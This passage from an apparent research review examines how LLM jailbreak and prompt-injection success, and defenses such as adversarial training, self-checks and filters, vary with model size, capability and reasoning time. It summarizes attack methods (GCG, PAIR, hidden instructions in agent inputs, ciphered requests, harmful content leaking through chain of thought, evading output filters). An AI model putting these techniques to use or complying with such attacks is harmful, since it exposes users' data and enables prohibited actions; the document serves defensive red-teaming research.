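Limited capability is a smaller problem in the usual test models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, than in models under 2 billion. Llama 3.1 8B evidently handled contrastive questions and the second form of dialogue injection well enough for both to succeed about two-thirds of the time. The check is most useful for long conversations, unusual encodings and tasks with many tool calls, which even these models may fail to follow.

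## Evidence that capability helps a model resist attack

Capability may also help a model recognize the purpose of a disguised request. The strongest evidence that capability protects models comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who also identified the four unusually robust early Llama models.

### The gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs in its first version. The later version, from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, covers more than 600, with 29 targets. The attackers were language models that imitated human attackers and tried to get the targets to answer the first 50 requests in HarmBench. The attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

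Targets' MMLU-Pro scores explained 83% of the variation in the highest ASR that any attacker reached on them (R² = 0.83), a correlation of about −0.91. This is much stronger than the correlations with size in Niloy and Rahaman and in the study of 59 small models. However, the 83% leaves out four early Llama models, about one target in seven, and removing the models that fit worst makes a trend look stronger.

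The researchers also fitted a formula that uses the capability of both models. If the attacker scores *a* on MMLU-Pro and the target scores *t*, the capability gap is

$$\text{gap}=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for more than one from 0.50 to 0.55. The formula then says that

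$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=k\cdot\text{gap}+b,$$

with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. For an attacker that scores 0.60 and a target that scores 0.40, the gap is 0.41 − (−0.41), or 0.81 before rounding. The right-hand side is 1.73 × 0.81 − 0.79 = 0.61, which means an ASR of about 65%. If the target scores 0.80 instead, the gap is −0.98 and the ASR is about 8%.

The paper's text gives *b* as −0.79, but the minus sign may be a mistake. When the paper fits each target separately, *b* is positive for 19 of the 23 targets that aren't outliers. The paper also calls attackers highly effective against equally capable targets, which is more consistent with an ASR of 69% than 31%. The table shows how much the sign matters for an attacker that scores 0.60.

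| Target's MMLU-Pro score | ASR if *b* = −0.79 | ASR if *b* = +0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 65% | 90% |
| 0.60 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.80 | 8% | 29% |

Quoting any of these percentages as a prediction for a particular model would be unwise. The comparison between targets is safer because *b* cancels out of it. With either sign of *b*, the odds of success are about 22 times higher against the target at 0.40 than against the one at 0.80.

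Even that comparison, which uses one line for two different targets, assumes that making the target more capable has the same effect as making the attacker less capable by an equal amount. When researchers fit a line to a single target, the gap changes only because the attacker changes, so the slope measures how much a better attacker helps. The assumption can be only roughly true, since *b* varies from target to target. The gap is also a looser guide than the figure of 83% might suggest, because the average R² was 0.64 in the separate fits, which include the outliers.

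Each pair's ASR is also imprecise, because it comes from only 50 requests. Chance errors should mostly average out over hundreds of pairs, but all the pairs use the same 50 requests, which are the first 50 on a list and may not be typical of the rest.

Panfilov and colleagues use the formula to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. They treat a person as an attacker with a fixed score on MMLU-Pro. This assumes that an exam score measures jailbreaking skill in people the same way it does in models, that people won't get better at jailbreaking, and that the trend continues for targets more capable than any in the study. The first assumption seems particularly doubtful, because someone can be very good at misleading a chatbot without knowing much chemistry or law, and people can share successful prompts.

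### Studies of relative size and safety benchmarks

A similar experiment compared models by size instead of capability. In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams (2026) ran about 6,000 conversations between attacker and target models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. They used 30 requests from JailbreakBench about disinformation, malware and physical harm, and gave the attacker up to five turns. Three language models rated the harmfulness of the target's answers from 1 to 5. The average rating rose with the logarithm of the ratio of attacker size to target size, with a correlation of 0.51.

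This seems to mean that larger targets are safer, but the same correlation could appear if the target's size made no difference at all. The logarithm of the ratio is the attacker's log size minus the target's log size:

$$\log\frac{A}{T}=\log A-\log T.$$

Suppose harm depends only on the attacker's size, with a correlation of 0.72. If attackers and targets are equally spread in size and every attacker meets every target, the correlation between harm and the log ratio is 0.72/√2, or about 0.51. The result is therefore compatible with size helping only the attacker.

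Other results from the experiment also suggest that the attacker mattered more than the target. Average harm varied more across attackers (variance 0.180) than across targets (0.097). Attackers that refused to take part more often tended to cause less harm (correlation −0.93). Llama 3.1 8B refused 59% of the time, compared with 0.3% for Qwen2.5 72B. Nathanson and colleagues removed the conversations in which the attacker refused, which left 4,684. But a model that often refuses may also write weaker attacks when it does take part, so the ranking of attackers may partly reflect their safety training. The researchers call their findings correlational and warn that larger models also differ in their data and safety training.

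*Safetywashing* (2024) raises the broader problem that a safety benchmark may mostly measure general capability. It found that scores on many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capabilities across dozens of chat models. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

Researchers have cited *Safetywashing* for seemingly opposite conclusions about jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues cite it as evidence that attacks succeed less often on more capable models. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, by OpenAI researchers (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), cites it for a negative correlation between robustness on jailbreak benchmarks and pretraining compute. Both could be accurate, because benchmarks differ and a model can be more capable than another that took more compute to train. Anyone who cites *Safetywashing*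 on jailbreaks should therefore name the benchmark and say whether the comparison is with capability or compute.

### A public competition to break AI agents

All the attackers in these experiments were language models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which people attacked 22 frontier models from eight developers. The company Gray Swan AI ran the competition in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts.

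The models acted as agents in 44 simulated settings, with tools and rules to follow. In one setting, an assistant with access to medical records had to keep each patient's records private. Participants could attack directly, by chatting with the agent, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in material it would read. Direct attacks are closer to jailbreaks, and indirect ones are a form of prompt injection. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the attack succeeded.

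| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 | 17.1 |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0 | – | 7.0 |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 | 15.9 |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 | 12.7 |

Most attacks failed, but participants still found successful ones on every model for every violation that the organizers asked them to cause.

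The organizers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. More capable models, as measured by GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but it wasn't correspondingly more robust. A comparison by release date gave similar results. The paper concludes that there is little or no consistent link between capability and robustness.

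These results conflict less with Panfilov and colleagues' than they seem to. The competition included only frontier models, which probably differ much less in capability than the 29 targets did, and a narrow range makes any correlation look weaker. Suppose the true correlation across all models is −0.91 and the competition's models are a third (an invented figure) as spread out in capability. If the slope and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation among the competition's models will be about −0.59. With only 19 models, a few exceptions could easily make a correlation of that size look inconsistent.

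The competition still counts against the forecast about human attackers. People broke every model, and their attacks also worked on two models outside the competition, o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any protection that capability gives against people wasn't enough to stop a determined group from breaking the best models of early 2025. However, agents have more weaknesses than chatbots. Indirect attacks, which succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones, also don't test whether a model can recognize a disguised harmful request from its user.

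Developers have replaced most of those models since, and results for newer ones can be misleading if they combine the model's own robustness with the effect of filters. Suppose attacks succeed on an old model and a new one 20% of the time, but the developer surrounds the new model with filters that stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise work. The measured ASR is then

$$0.20\times(1-0.90)=0.02,$$

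or 2%. The new model looks ten times safer even though it is no better at resisting attacks. A low ASR in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests, is therefore good evidence about capability only if the test left the filters out or put the same ones around both models. The same applies to outside tests such as AISI's. Even results without filters don't isolate capability, because the developer may also have given the newer model more safety training.

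### Giving a model more time to reason

We can partly avoid this problem by varying how long one model reasons instead of comparing different models. Reasoning models generally do better on difficult problems if they can use more inference-time compute, meaning they write a longer chain of thought before answering. Since the model's parameters stay the same, differences in safety training can't explain a change in robustness.

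Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which they had not trained against the attacks in the study. Many experiments used artificial tasks in which it was obvious whether the attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, in which the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions. When the models reasoned more, attacks on most of these tasks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

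The researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks, mostly from StrongREJECT, and scored each model on the worst 10% of its answers to each request. Robustness to these jailbreaks rose almost steadily with reasoning time. But a language model given 25 attempts to reword a request usually succeeded within a few, however long the target reasoned.

They blame the scoring for much of this. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information on the same topic, which the target's rules may have allowed. The judge compared the answer with the original request and could still count it as a success. This explanation is plausible, since even people often disagreed about whether such answers were harmful. It also shows a limit to reasoning, because when the rules are unclear about whether to answer a question, a model can think for a long time and still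 give an answer that a judge considers harmful.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, presented in random order. The attackers didn't know which level they were facing. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each level, covering erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

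| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level took about 23 attempts to break on average, about twice as many as the lowest. That is a useful improvement but hardly makes the model safe. The middle three levels were almost the same. The averages are uncertain because each level had only 20 successes. If each attempt has a fixed chance of success, the 95% interval for the difference between the highest and lowest levels runs from about 1 to 23 attempts.

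More reasoning can also make an attack work better at first. In some of the arithmetic tests, an attack rarely succeeded when the model had very little time to reason, succeeded more often with somewhat more time, and almost never with a lot. The researchers think the model couldn't follow what the attacker wanted when it had very little time. This resembles *JailBound*'s hypothesis about why mid-sized models might be the most vulnerable, except that here the rise and fall occurred within a single model.

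### Replies using open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set limits of 100 to 16,000 tokens on the chain of thought. If the model reached the limit, they made it answer immediately, and if it stopped early, they prompted it to continue.

More reasoning made most models better at ignoring instructions hidden in text. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them at the shortest reasoning limit and 75% at the longest. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its system prompt also rose, from about 60% to 80%. But the system prompt included a rule against following instructions in the text, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped mainly by making the models notice and obey this rule. The gain may be much smaller without it.

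Longer reasoning hardly affected how often the models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit. These were plain requests rather than jailbreaks, which may explain why the result was less favorable than OpenAI's on the 35 jailbreaks. Reasoning could help a model work out what a disguised request is for, but the purpose of a plain request is already clear. Whether the model refuses it probably depends more on which requests it was trained to refuse.

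There is a further problem if the attacker can read the chain of thought, as anyone who runs an open model can. A model may write out harmful information while reasoning and then refuse to include it in the answer. If there is a chance *p* of this happening at each token, the chance that it happens somewhere in *L* tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If *p* were 0.0001, a made-up value, the chance would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In practice *p* varies from token to token, but adding tokens can never lower the overall chance. When Wu and colleagues judged only the chain of thought, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as reasoning got longer. Against hidden instructions, the robustness of a 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 fell from about 90% to under 20%.

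How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions can copy them from the chain of thought, but one who wants an agent to send an email usually gains nothing if the agent considers sending it and decides not to. Evaluators testing jailbreaks on open reasoning models should therefore judge the reasoning as well as the final answer. Otherwise, a model could seem to become safer while giving the attacker more.

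Reasoning helped less in the competition to break AI agents than in OpenAI's experiments. Turning on reasoning made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and giving o3-mini more time to reason made almost no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no more robust than earlier Gemini models that didn't reason, though this comparison is weaker because it involves different models. Competitors could change their attacks, which may be why the results were less encouraging than those from tests with fixed jailbreaks.

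*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps some models more than others because extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust. It suggests this happens because the parts of an attacked input are more like those models' training data. Its experiments covered several models, types of attack and ways of adding computation, and differences in model size didn't explain the results. The competition results fit this idea. The Claude models were the most robust and o3-mini was among the most vulnerable to attacks developed on other models, but these are far too few models to confirm it.

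If the idea is right, reasoning can't replace safety training, because its benefit depends on that training. A test that turns reasoning on for a model with poor safety training could find almost no benefit, even if the same amount of reasoning would make a better-trained model considerably safer.

### Why studies of size and capability disagree

Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between robustness and size, while Panfilov and colleagues found a strong one between robustness and capability. One reason both could be right is that capability differs much more across a varied set of models than between two sizes in one family. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model scores 0.30 on MMLU-Pro and the 13-billion version scores 0.33. If the ASR is 50% on the smaller model, the capability-gap formula predicts 44% on the larger one, assuming that *b* is the same for both. Mazeika and colleagues'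 tests were too small to detect a difference of 6 points reliably. (The two scores are invented.)

Whether capability helps also depends on the kind of attack. A more capable target may recognize tricks written by a weaker language model, but it has no obvious advantage against GCG, which computes its changes from the target's parameters. This could explain why GCG worked about equally well on Llama 2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters. All three sizes of Llama 2 are also outliers in the capability study, so that family is a poor guide to the trend for other models.

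Some attacks worked better on larger or more capable models. In Meng and colleagues' tests, PAIR, an attack written by a language model, succeeded more often on the larger model in all four pairs. Crescendo also worked better on the more capable of the 59 small models. These small models may have been in a range where attack success rises with capability because extra capability mainly helps a model follow the attack, but this explanation is less convincing for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Capability therefore seems to help against many attacks written in ordinary language, rather than against jailbreaks in general.

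Better safety training probably explains part of the trend with capability, since models with high MMLU-Pro scores tend to be newer. Llama 3 8B, which appears to have had adversarial training, illustrates how much training might matter. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to give models of different capability the same safety training, or give models of equal capability different amounts of it. The experiments on reasoning time come closest to this, and they suggest that capability itself has some effect, at least when the rules are clear.

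How much protection this provides also depends on whether attackers improve. In the capability-gap formula, the predicted ASR falls sharply when targets improve from 0.40 to 0.80 and the attacker stays at 0.60. But if the attacker also improves from 0.40 to 0.80, the gap is zero both times and the predicted ASR doesn't change. Attackers can switch to a better model whenever one becomes available, and open-weight models make this easy because nobody can take them back or stop people from removing their safety training.

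If an evaluator uses the same small model to attack both an 8-billion-parameter model and a frontier model, the frontier model may therefore seem much safer simply because the attacker is too weak. Retesting the frontier model with an attacker at least as capable as the target would show how much of the difference remains.

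## Whether a defense that works on a small model works on a large one

Researchers rarely measure a defense's effect on both small and large models. Existing results depend heavily on whether the defense retrains the model, relies on the model's judgment, or blocks requests without using the model.

### Adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* covers the widest range of sizes, with adversarially trained Pythia classifiers of up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers of up to 7 billion. In each round of training, the researchers ran GCG against the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and ordinary data. They increased the number of GCG steps from 8 in the early rounds to 64 in the last because the models became harder to break.

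Five rounds cut the attack success rate (ASR) from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds cut it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. The defense therefore worked at every size tested. However, the models were classifiers, so the experiment couldn't test whether a chat model would start refusing harmless requests.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given ASR, but more computation, because each round uses more of it on a larger model. Models of all sizes improved at about the same rate, so the larger models that started ahead reached a given ASR sooner without learning faster, and their lead did not grow.

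The rate of improvement was similar on a logit scale, where equal progress means dividing the odds of a successful attack by the same number. In percentage points, the same progress can look quite different. Suppose attacks succeed 95% of the time on a small model and 60% of the time on a large one before training. (These figures are invented.)

| Training divides the odds by | ASR, small model | Effect (points) | ASR, large model | Effect (points) |
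|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 46 | 7% | 53 |
| 400 | 5% | 90 | 0.4% | 60 |

The effect is larger on the large model after a little training, but larger on the small model after a lot of training, because the small model started from a higher rate and had more room to fall. The change in odds is a better guide to the result on a larger classifier than the change in percentage points.

Other kinds of safety training may scale differently. RLHF had a larger effect on larger models in Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, though their preference scores are hard to compare with an attack success rate on a spam filter.

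### When the attack differs from the training

Developers rarely know in advance which attacks people will use. Classifiers of every size that were trained against GCG also resisted the weaker BEAST attack and a version of GCG with twice as many steps. Size made little difference to how well the protection carried over to these attacks.

Model size mattered more when the attack string moved. During training, GCG had always put the string at the end of the text. When the researchers inserted it 90% of the way through instead, the large Pythia spam classifiers kept most of their protection, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no size resisted reliably, though they ran this attack with only one random seed because it took so much compute. A test on a small model would have understated how well the defense works on large models in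 the first case, and correctly shown it to be unreliable in the second. Protection also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, stayed protected when the string moved within a spam email, but not on the harder task of picking the more harmless of two conversations.

Testing only small models can also make a defense look much better than it is. The researchers trained some Pythia models on random strings, which take far less compute to produce than GCG's attack strings, and then attacked the models with GCG. This training cut GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models, but it hardly helped on larger ones.

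The researchers suspect that training on random strings teaches a model roughly to treat odd text at the end of a prompt as a sign of an attack. This is enough to help a model that fails almost every time, but larger models start from a lower ASR and need more sophisticated attacks to train on if they are to improve. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, something similar could happen when a developer trains a chat model on a fixed list of old jailbreaks. A weakly trained small model might learn to distrust elaborate role-play, but a flagship model that already does would gain little.

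This warning applies more to very small models than to the usual test models. The Pythia series starts at 7.6 million parameters, so a model with 7 billion would be one of the larger ones in the study. The study's results can't show whether going from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters has a similar effect to going from 8 million to 8 billion.

### More computation for both sides

The study also measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after a given amount of adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the results lie roughly on a straight line for each model, which corresponds to

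$$A=c\,D^{\,s}.$$

Here *A* is the attacker's computation per text, *D* is the computation spent on adversarial training, *s* is the slope of the line and *c* is a constant for that model. The slope was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling the training computation would multiply the computation an attacker needs by only 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their computation would succeed more than 2% of the time. To double the computation an attacker needs, the defender would have to use four times as much in training. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

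A slope below 1 describes how attack and defense compute grow relative to each other, so it doesn't mean that attacking takes less compute than defending. A developer trains the model once, while the attacker has to spend compute again on every text. The lines also shifted in the defender's favor as models got larger. The researchers suggest that if this continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

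That forecast extrapolates a long way from classifiers of at most 12 billion parameters on tasks such as spotting spam. It also depends on how the lines shift with model size, which nobody can learn by testing one model, however many attacks they run.

### Training methods developed on 7 to 8 billion parameters

There is little evidence on chat models. R2D2, the adversarial training method that Mazeika and colleagues applied to Mistral 7B, lowered the success rate of every attack they tried, though it helped less against PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot, in which a language model writes the prompts. The R2D2 model seemed only modestly less useful, scoring 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. These results all come from one model size.

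The classifier experiments suggest that protection against GCG and its close relatives would probably carry over to a model with 70 billion parameters, but the weakness against PAIR might well remain. Moving a GCG string to the front of the text was enough to defeat classifiers of every size, and PAIR's fluent prose differs from GCG's strings much more than that. This is only an educated guess, because a chat model could learn a more general lesson about harmful requests than a spam filter can learn about spam.

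Testing the guess should take roughly 1,280 GPU-hours to train a 70-billion-parameter model with R2D2, plus the estimated 667 or so for a GCG run given earlier. That is a lot of computation for a university group, but very little for a company that trains models of this size.

Circuit breakers are another defense that researchers developed on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method trains a model to disrupt its own internal activations when it starts to produce something harmful. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* lists circuit breakers among the defenses worth studying at different scales. Because the method works on a model's own activations, developers have to repeat the training for each model, and they can't infer from a good result at 8 billion parameters how strong the effect will be on a larger one.

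The same is true of GUARD-SLM, the filter that reads the target's activations. Mia and colleagues report that on Llama 2 7B, eight of nine attacks never succeeded against it and the ninth succeeded 0.74% of the time. They also attacked three models of 13 to 14 billion parameters but didn't add the defense to them, explaining that extracting activations from large models can take a lot of computation.

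The expense seems manageable, at least for a 70-billion-parameter model. Their training data contain 94,320 prompts, and the filter needs one pass through the model for each. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. If every prompt had 1,000 tokens, which is probably generous, the total would be

$$94{,}320\times 1{,}000\times 2\times 70\times 10^{9}\approx 1.3\times 10^{19}\ \text{operations},$$

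or about 30 GPU-hours on A100s running at 40% of their top speed. Running the attacks to test the filter would cost extra, but fitting it is much cheaper than a single GCG run on the same model.

### Defenses that rely on the target's own judgment

Self-checks are easier to study across sizes because they need no training. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested SAGE and SelfDefend on Llama 3.3 70B and the three small models. SAGE relies on the target's assessment, and SelfDefend relies on a separate model's. The paper tested LLM Self Defense and LlamaGuard on the small models only. LLM Self Defense has the target judge its own answer in a second call, and LlamaGuard is a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests.

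The table shows the defense effect, calculated from counts in *Depth, Not Breadth* of how many of 100 requests the attack succeeded on at least once in 100 tries. A dash means there is no result.

| Target model | Broken without defense | SAGE | LLM Self Defense | SelfDefend | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 37 | 8 | 75 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 | 81 | 1 | 78 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 | 85 | 39 | 76 | 87 |
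| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 | 70 | – | 77 | – |

The two defenses that rely on the target's judgment varied widely from model to model. LLM Self Defense protected 39 requests on Gemma and one on Qwen. SAGE did much better on the large Llama than on the small one, but better still on Qwen and Gemma, which are about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher estimating SAGE's effect on the large Llama would have been 33 points too low using results from the small Llama and 15 points too high using results from Gemma.

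The researchers don't treat the difference between the two Llamas as evidence of a trend with size. They have only four targets, and Llama 3.1 and 3.3 are different generations, so differences in how Meta trained them may explain the result.

The large Llama fits the earlier finding that SAGE works best on targets that act on their own assessment. Under SAGE, it refused in 70% of its responses, more often than the small Llama but less often than Qwen and Gemma, and the number of requests on which the attack succeeded was also between theirs. The researchers had recorded this prediction before testing it. But the pattern weakened or no longer held when they changed the wording of SAGE's instructions on the small models, so it may hold only for one version of the prompt.

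The size of SAGE's effect also depends on how randomly the target generates text. The results above come from a temperature of 1, which makes a model's answer vary from one try to the next. Since SAGE's verdict is part of the target's response, the verdict varies too. An attacker with 100 tries gets 100 chances at a favorable verdict. At a temperature of 0, where repeating a prompt gives nearly the same response, the attack broke these numbers of requests:

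| Target model | No defense | SAGE | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 1 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 0 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 14 | 67 |

Now SAGE's effect is the same on both Llamas. The exact match is partly luck, since with 100 requests each effect is uncertain by about 10 points. Even so, the small Llama would have seemed an excellent substitute for the large one at a temperature of 0 but a poor one at a temperature of 1. Whether a self-check carries over from a small model to a large one therefore depends partly on how many tries the attacker gets and on the deployed model's settings.

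The effect of simple reminders and examples of refusals also depends on how readily the model refuses. In Mia and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, adding examples of refused requests to the prompt kept the ASR of all nine attacks at 5% or lower. In Luo and Han's tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the same kind of defense reduced ASR by an average of only 12%. The comparison is rough because the attacks, judges and numbers of tries differed, but it fits the earlier point that Llama 2 may need only a slight push to refuse.

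Luo and Han also tested two defenses that add an optimized string to the user's prompt. Each reduced ASR by only about 2%. Perhaps such strings work well only on the models they were optimized for, in which case a string tuned on a small model would do little to protect a large one. Luo and Han didn't test this, and the strings might just be weak against the attacks they used.

### Separate filters

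SelfDefend's effect on Llama 3.3 70B was within 2 points of its effect on each of the small models. So a small target model can be a good stand-in for a larger one when a separate model decides what to block.

The steady effects also depended on the targets being almost equally vulnerable without a defense. If a filter blocks some prompts and leaves the target unchanged, its effect is

$$\Delta=\mathrm{ASR}(f,\text{no defense})\times P(\text{blocked}\mid\text{would have succeeded}).$$

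A filter that blocks 90% of the prompts that would have succeeded lowers an attack success rate of 60% by 54 percentage points, but lowers a rate of 10% by only 9. The percentage reduction is 90% in both cases, so it is the better number to use when extrapolating from a small model to a more robust one. Judging how much harm the filter prevents on the more robust model requires the drop in percentage points.

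Even the percentage reduction can change between models, because different prompts may succeed on each. In an invented example, half the prompts are crude and half are subtle, and the filter blocks 95% of the crude ones and 40% of the subtle ones. If 80% of both kinds succeed on a small model, the filter lowers its ASR from 80% to 26%, a reduction of 68%. If 10% of the crude prompts and 60% of the subtle ones succeed on a large model, the filter lowers its ASR from 35% to 18%, a reduction of 48%. The filter looks better on the small model because it blocks crude prompts that the large model would have refused anyway.

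*Depth, Not Breadth* measures separately whether a request gets past a filter and whether the model then gives a harmful answer. One filter, built around a classifier called WildGuard, let through the same number of requests for each of the three small models. With 100 tries each, 93 of 100 requests got past it when the attack scrambled their letters and 60 when the attack disguised them as code. How often those requests then led to a harmful answer depended on the model. Across the three models and two such filters, between 21% and 84% of the scrambled requests that got through led to a harmful answer, compared with 88% to 100% of those disguised as code, a difference that testing the filter alone would have missed.

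A filter may also fail when the target model is more capable than the filter. A 7-billion-parameter filter may be unable to read a complicated cipher, which does little harm if the target can't read it either, but a frontier model might decode the request and answer it. Mazeika and colleagues note that a jailbroken model can also help its user evade an output filter, for example by writing the answer in code. More capable models are probably better at this. A test on a small target could therefore miss these weaknesses.

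Luo and Han directly tested whether filters carry over to newer models. They chose three combinations of defenses using attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then tried them on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a mostly new set of requests. The table gives the average percentage reduction in ASR.

| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
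| Input filters, self-reminder and output filters | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| Input and output filters | 94.6 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
| Two input filters | 86.7 | 90.4 | 84.8 |

The reductions hardly changed even though the targets were years newer, which is encouraging for anyone who tests filters on old models. But the two newer models are the small versions in their families, so the result is better evidence that the combinations carry over between generations than that they carry over to frontier models. Luo and Han also chose attacks for their success against undefended models, and an attacker who knew about the filters might do better. The filters also rejected some harmless prompts. Without a defense, neither newer model rejected any of the 250 tested, but the two larger combinations rejected 7% to 8% of them, and the pair of input filters rejected 1.2%.

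Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate filters that screen the inputs and outputs of its Claude models. An attack on a protected Claude model has to get past the classifiers and also get the model to answer, so either the classifiers or the model's own refusal could have stopped a failed attack. Anyone using such filters with another model would need to know what share of otherwise successful attacks they block, and would still have to check whether different attacks succeed on that model.

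### Choosing a model by its behavior

A researcher who can tune a defense on only a few models needs to know which ones are most like the model they want to protect. Helm and colleagues compared two ways of choosing them. One is to use models from the same company, such as a small Llama model in place of a large one, because people often assume these are the best substitutes for each other. The other is to use models that give similar answers.

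Their method needs only the models' text. They send the same *m* prompts to every model, and a separate program called an embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If μ<sub>f,j</sub> is the average list for model *f*'s answers to prompt *j*, the distance between models *f* and *g* is

$$D(f,g)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert\mu_{f,j}-\mu_{g,j}\rVert^{2}}.$$

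Two models are close if they tend to give similar answers to the same prompts. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, places the models on a map, usually with eight dimensions, that preserves these distances as well as possible.

They mapped 82 models from 24 providers, from Llama 3.2 1B to large proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each of 23 development models, they tried 220 examples of a refused attack, placing one at a time ahead of the user's prompt, and kept the example that lowered the attack success rate the most. They then measured how much these examples lowered the rate on other models.

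A defense worked less well the more the new model differed from the one it was tuned on. For the 30 target models that had a development model from the same provider, the table compares two ways of choosing which development model's defense to use. Each figure is the average drop in attack success rate (ASR), in percentage points.

| Source of the defense | Keyword judge | Language model as judge |
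|---|---|---|
| A model from the same provider | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| The model with the most similar behavior | 32.7 | 22.1 |

Choosing by similar behavior has an advantage of 4.1 points under the keyword judge, which counts an answer as harmful if it lacks certain refusal phrases. With a language model as the judge, the advantage is 0.9 points. Both differences are statistically significant, but the second is too small to matter much in practice. Under the keyword judge, choosing by similar behavior did better on 14 targets and worse on 8, with 8 ties. Its median win was 8.7 points, compared with a median loss of 0.8.

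A refusal example tuned on a randomly chosen model worked no better on other models than an untuned example picked at random, according to the keyword judge. The same was true of examples tuned on a model from the same provider. Tuning on a random model did give a modest advantage according to the language model judge. Most of the protection therefore came from including any refusal example at all, and people who develop a defense on one model may find that tuning the example adds little protection on others.

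Helm and colleagues used the map to pick three development models that were near as many of the other models as possible. Borrowing the defense from the nearest of these three gave 93% of the benefit of borrowing from the nearest of all 23, as measured by the keyword judge, and 99% as measured by the other judge. This calculation covers only the 15 targets on which they had tried every development model's defense, so three may not be enough for other collections of models.

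The study doesn't directly test the effect of size, because it compares models by behavior and provider. If a small open model is close to a large closed one on the map, it may be better for tuning refusal examples than a small model from the large one's developer. This would need checking for other defenses, since Helm and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond refusal examples. Those examples also made models refuse many harmless requests.

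The method is limited to black-box defenses, which change the prompt or its context and leave the model's internals alone. Two models can give very similar answers while computing them in different ways, so closeness on the map doesn't help predict whether GUARD-SLM or adversarial training will work on a larger model. For these defenses, a developer has to repeat the training on the larger model and test the result with attacks.

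## How to run and report a test on one model

A researcher with a new defense and one 8-billion-parameter model can still produce a result others can use. The steps, in order, are to write down the claim, measure the undefended baseline, run the same requests with and without the defense, attack the defense adaptively, measure over-refusal and lost usefulness, check the judge, add models if the claim requires them, and write the report.

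### Write down the claim

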